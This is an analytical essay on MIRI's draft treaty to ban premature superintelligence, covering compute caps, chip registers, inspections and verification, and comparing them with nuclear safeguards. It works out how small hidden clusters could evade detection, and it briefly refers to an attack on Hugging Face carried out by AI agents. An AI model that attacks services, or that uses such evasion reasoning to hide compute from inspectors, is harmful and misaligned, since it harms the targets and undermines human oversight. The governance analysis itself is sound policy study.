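No existing international body can send inspectors into a company's AI data centre. The most fully drafted proposal for one that could is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty text of fifteen articles with commentary. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. A shorter paper with the same title, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), appeared in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026.

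The treaty would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such a system is hard to recognise in advance, as are the long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues proposed to ban in 2024. The draft therefore limits training compute, chips and research, which inspectors can count or watch. Anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

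### The limits on training

The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Models that existed when the treaty took effect could stay in use, but any further training would be limited to 10²³ operations. Only training runs above 10²² operations would need approval in advance. The coalition of member countries could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

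The main cap is so low that frontier developers would have to stop training new frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times as much compute as the cap allows, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about forty times as much. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) traces the first real compute threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. That threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same as in California's law today, and crossing it only triggered a duty to report.

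Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The cap on compute errs on the low side because of what MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls "fundamental uncertainty" about how much compute would produce dangerous capabilities. The draft describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

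### From declaration to withdrawal

The United States and China would run the system as the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only when all its members agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

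The treaty would start by controlling the specialised chips that train and run AI. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The register would list each cluster's location, chips and network connections, and governments would update it every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

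The draft's own timetable suggests that 120 days is too short. Scher and colleagues expect governments to identify clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but allow about two years for the rest.

The treaty would control new chips starting at the factory. This is practical because the supply chain depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the treaty.

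A developer that wanted to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to show inspectors all of its training code and data. Two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, would have to approve the run in writing after checking that it used only techniques from an approved list. The inspectors could not take any data away. During the run, the technical body could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

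Limiting chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or spreads training across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. Governments would monitor some of the restricted research and prohibit the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside organisations. The draft estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, whom governments could plausibly track, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

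A country that suspected another of cheating would ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, while officials from other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These range from sabotage by hacking to military strikes on data centres. The draft treats force as a last resort, and an attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop.

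The need for consensus weakens this procedure in the most important cases. If the United States or China were suspected of running a secret project, it could veto both the inspection and the finding of a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models its inspections, avoids this problem because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Under the AI treaty, each power would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers protection and asylum. Each could also take protective action alone, which the council would review afterwards.

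A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to give up or disable its AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still face protective actions if it later tried to build superintelligence. But a government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate. The commentary calls withdrawal a difficult problem and cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

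### How long a hidden project would take

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that capacity, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 10²¹ in a 30-day month (about 2.6 million seconds). Reaching the cap of 10²⁴ operations within a month would therefore take about 1,000 chips, and a hidden cluster of 100 chips would need about 290 days.

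| H100s | Time to 10²³ (limit for existing models) | Time to 10²⁴ (limit for new models) | How easy the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | Owners need not declare it |
| 100 | 29 days | 290 days | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |

The last column follows the draft's assessment. The draft's own time estimates are shorter because they assume a run uses half of a chip's capacity and a less precise number format that doubles the speed. On those assumptions, 100 chips would reach the cap in 117 days.

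A hundred chips are easy to hide because they fit in about a dozen servers and draw about 70 kilowatts before cooling, less than a large supermarket. A thousand are harder to hide, but they are not difficult to obtain. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade, but even 1,000 chips, one per cent of the lower figure, would be enough to reach the cap in a month.

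But reaching the cap on training compute would not in itself produce superintelligence, since dozens of existing models have already passed it. Matching the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take more than 30 years with 100 chips and about four months with 10,000. Satellites can detect the buildings and power lines of a site with 10,000 chips, so the treaty would be much better at preventing a large secret project than a small one.

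### Why the cap is weaker for agents

Those times assume that algorithms don't improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has historically fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, work that now takes 100 hidden chips 290 days would take 97 days after one year, 32 after two and 11 after three. After three years, a cluster of 16 chips, which nobody would monitor, could do the same work in 67 days instead of five years. A single discovery can also suddenly reduce the compute needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by an estimated factor of 7.2.

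To keep pace, the coalition would have to cut the size of unmonitored clusters by two-thirds every year, until it was monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable, so they include the ban on research to avoid it. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but the cap on it depends on research restrictions that are much harder to verify.

For agents, further training of existing models may matter more than the cap on new ones. Anyone could take an open-weight model released before the treaty and use reinforcement learning to make it a better agent. The treaty would limit such training to 10²³ operations. Sixteen unmonitored chips could reach that limit in six months, or in about ten weeks on the draft's assumptions, and a hidden cluster of 100 could reach it in a month. It is uncertain whether that much training would make an agent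 dangerous, but this limit would be much easier to break secretly than the one on new models.

Clearer prompts, new tools, better scaffolding or more computing power while an agent works may improve it without further training, so the treaty's limits on training do not cover them. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a 2024 paper from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, argues more generally that compute is a poor measure of both capability and risk. Developers have an interest in avoiding compute thresholds, but Osogami's work on inference compute supports the criticism. The treaty partly addresses the problem by having the technical body test models regularly and tighten the limits if old models prove more capable than expected.

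Existing agents would also keep running. Both models behind the attack on Hugging Face had already completed their main training, so a treaty that took effect the day before the attack would not have removed them. It would restrain their successors, but other institutions would still have to deal with the agents people already use.

### Telling what a chip is doing

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what the chips are computing. They mainly need to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. In a talk, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledged how hard it is to separate harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones. The draft lists several methods, which are not equally ready:

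- *Watching the site.* Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic can show that chips are busy and give some clues about the work. Most of this equipment exists.
- *Slowing the connections.* When many chips train a model together, they have to exchange results constantly, while inference requires much less traffic. Slow cables could therefore allow inference but prevent large-scale training.
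- *Repeating declared work.* The operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs to see whether the results match. If the declared work does not account for all of the chips' time, the operator has to explain the rest.
- *Controls inside the chip.* The hardware itself could report how people use it, or let the council switch it off remotely.

Slow connections would be less effective against the training of agents. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is ordinary inference, and the chips exchange updates only occasionally. Inspectors could check this kind of training better by repeating declared work, but they would have to see code and data that companies and armies want to keep secret.

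Controls inside the chip are the furthest from ready. The draft relies on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that engineers would need two to five years to develop controls that could resist a capable government trying to cheat undetected. Less secure versions might take only months. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report and called research on AI verification "nascent". Once engineers had a secure design, new chips might take another four years, although retrofitting old ones could be quicker. A software update could make existing chips report their location sooner, but owners could refuse to install it.

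Until better tools exist, inspectors would have to stay on site, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. This default is safe but could be very expensive. If verification proved harder than expected, businesses would lose computing power they were using for permitted work.

Checking that a permitted model is not doing forbidden AI research is harder still. The draft says that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough at such research for this to matter much. That judgement is more than a year old, and Amodei already wants outside testers to check models for this ability. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more of this monitoring a treaty would need.

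### What carries over from nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the model for much of this system. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks that none of it goes missing. These checks are called safeguards. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has tampered with equipment or material.

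Inspectors who check only what a country declares can miss a secret programme, as happened in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

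The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear industry, including some research and the manufacture of equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

An AI treaty therefore needs both a register of data centres and a search for undeclared ones. The draft treaty includes such a search from the start, using sales records, satellite images, power use, interviews and whistleblowers. Chips also share some of the features that make nuclear material controllable. They are hard to manufacture, only a few companies make the necessary equipment, and inspectors can count them and seal the rooms that hold them.

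Other advantages of nuclear inspection do not carry over to AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, so a missing kilogram shows up in the accounts, and tiny particles on a surface can reveal enrichment that stopped years ago. A chip keeps no comparable trace of its past computations. A trained model is also easier to move than uranium. Inspectors who reach a secret enrichment plant late may still recover the uranium, but by the time they reach a secret data centre, its owners could have copied a finished model to another country.

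The IAEA aims to detect the loss of enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb within about a month, roughly the time a country would need to turn it into a weapon. A training run on 1,000 hidden chips would also take about a month to reach the treaty's compute cap, so inspectors would have about that long to find them. With 100 chips, the run would take most of a year. However, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI needs, whereas the IAEA knows approximately how much uranium a bomb needs.

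The agency also does most of its inspecting in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas under the AI treaty the two countries running it would most need inspection. A closer precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile sites hundreds of times in the first few years. But START I let each side keep up to 6,000 deployed warheads, while the AI treaty would require both powers to stop their most advanced work.

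### The costs its authors accept

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty has serious drawbacks. People would forgo the benefits of more capable AI for as long as it lasted, possibly decades, and it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The United States would also give up its lead in AI. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into a unilateral American pause, so they consider giving up the lead a small sacrifice to prevent extinction. A government that did not expect extinction would value the lead more highly.

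Verification could also leak secrets. The rules on reading code and data on site would help, but the technical body would have to pass everything it learned about compliance to the United States and China. A French or Japanese developer could therefore reveal its methods to the governments of its main competitors. Military data centres could have lighter physical inspections to protect secrets, which would also make it easier to hide a forbidden project there.

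The last drawback they list is that some of the treaty's powers could help authoritarian governments. An agency that tracks researchers, controls what they publish and knows the location of every large cluster could use those powers against critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the current race carries a much greater risk of this kind. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

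The comparison is fair if the only alternative is an uncontrolled race, but governments could also choose licensing and outside audits, which would need much less surveillance of researchers. The treaty would also concentrate power in a few countries. Other members could recommend amendments, but only the Executive Council could adopt them, which at first would mean the United States and China. A country that never joined could have its data centres bombed under rules it had no part in writing. The draft justifies such strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and international lawyers dispute how far it permits a country to strike first.

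### Whether anyone would sign

The most obvious objection is that no major power would agree to such a treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist. An article in Persuasion that supports a moratorium also finds "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". The talks between Washington and Beijing in late 2026 did not include a limit on training.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or near miss, and that governments will then need a treaty text ready. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* (from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by two MIRI researchers) argues that any country that understood the danger would want to sign. It says that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because nobody wins a nuclear war.

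Having a draft ready is useful whether or not it is likely to be adopted. The argument about understanding is weaker, because it assumes that informed governments would agree with MIRI about the danger, and experts disagree about it. North Korea is also an awkward example, because fear of nuclear war may have kept it from using its weapons but did not stop it from building them, and the treaty has to stop countries from building dangerous AI.

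Some countries might stay outside the treaty and race ahead. MIRI argues that the treaty could still work if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible at first because no outsider could quickly copy the supply chain, but it becomes less plausible as algorithms improve and dangerous projects need fewer chips.

### Narrower agreements first

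The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) offers an alternative for critics who prefer smaller steps. It reports on a Washington forum of about 80 officials and experts, who favoured "no-regrets" measures, those worthwhile whether or not the most alarming forecasts come true. The policy options include government testing of models, exchanges of information with developers and closer coordination with allies, none of which requires China's consent or a halt to training.

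MIRI accepts that countries would probably not adopt its treaty all at once and outlines possible stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. Next, they would open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would then test ways to verify limits before agreeing to any. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but they have not announced any joint system for tracking chips.

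This gradual path conflicts with Scher and colleagues' warning that delay makes a treaty harder to verify, because more chips spread around the world and each one becomes more useful to a cheat. The conflict would be smaller if governments began with the slowest task, finding the smaller clusters, which takes about two years on the draft's timetable. Every later limit depends on knowing where the chips are. The United States and China could each start a national register of chips now without stopping any training runs.
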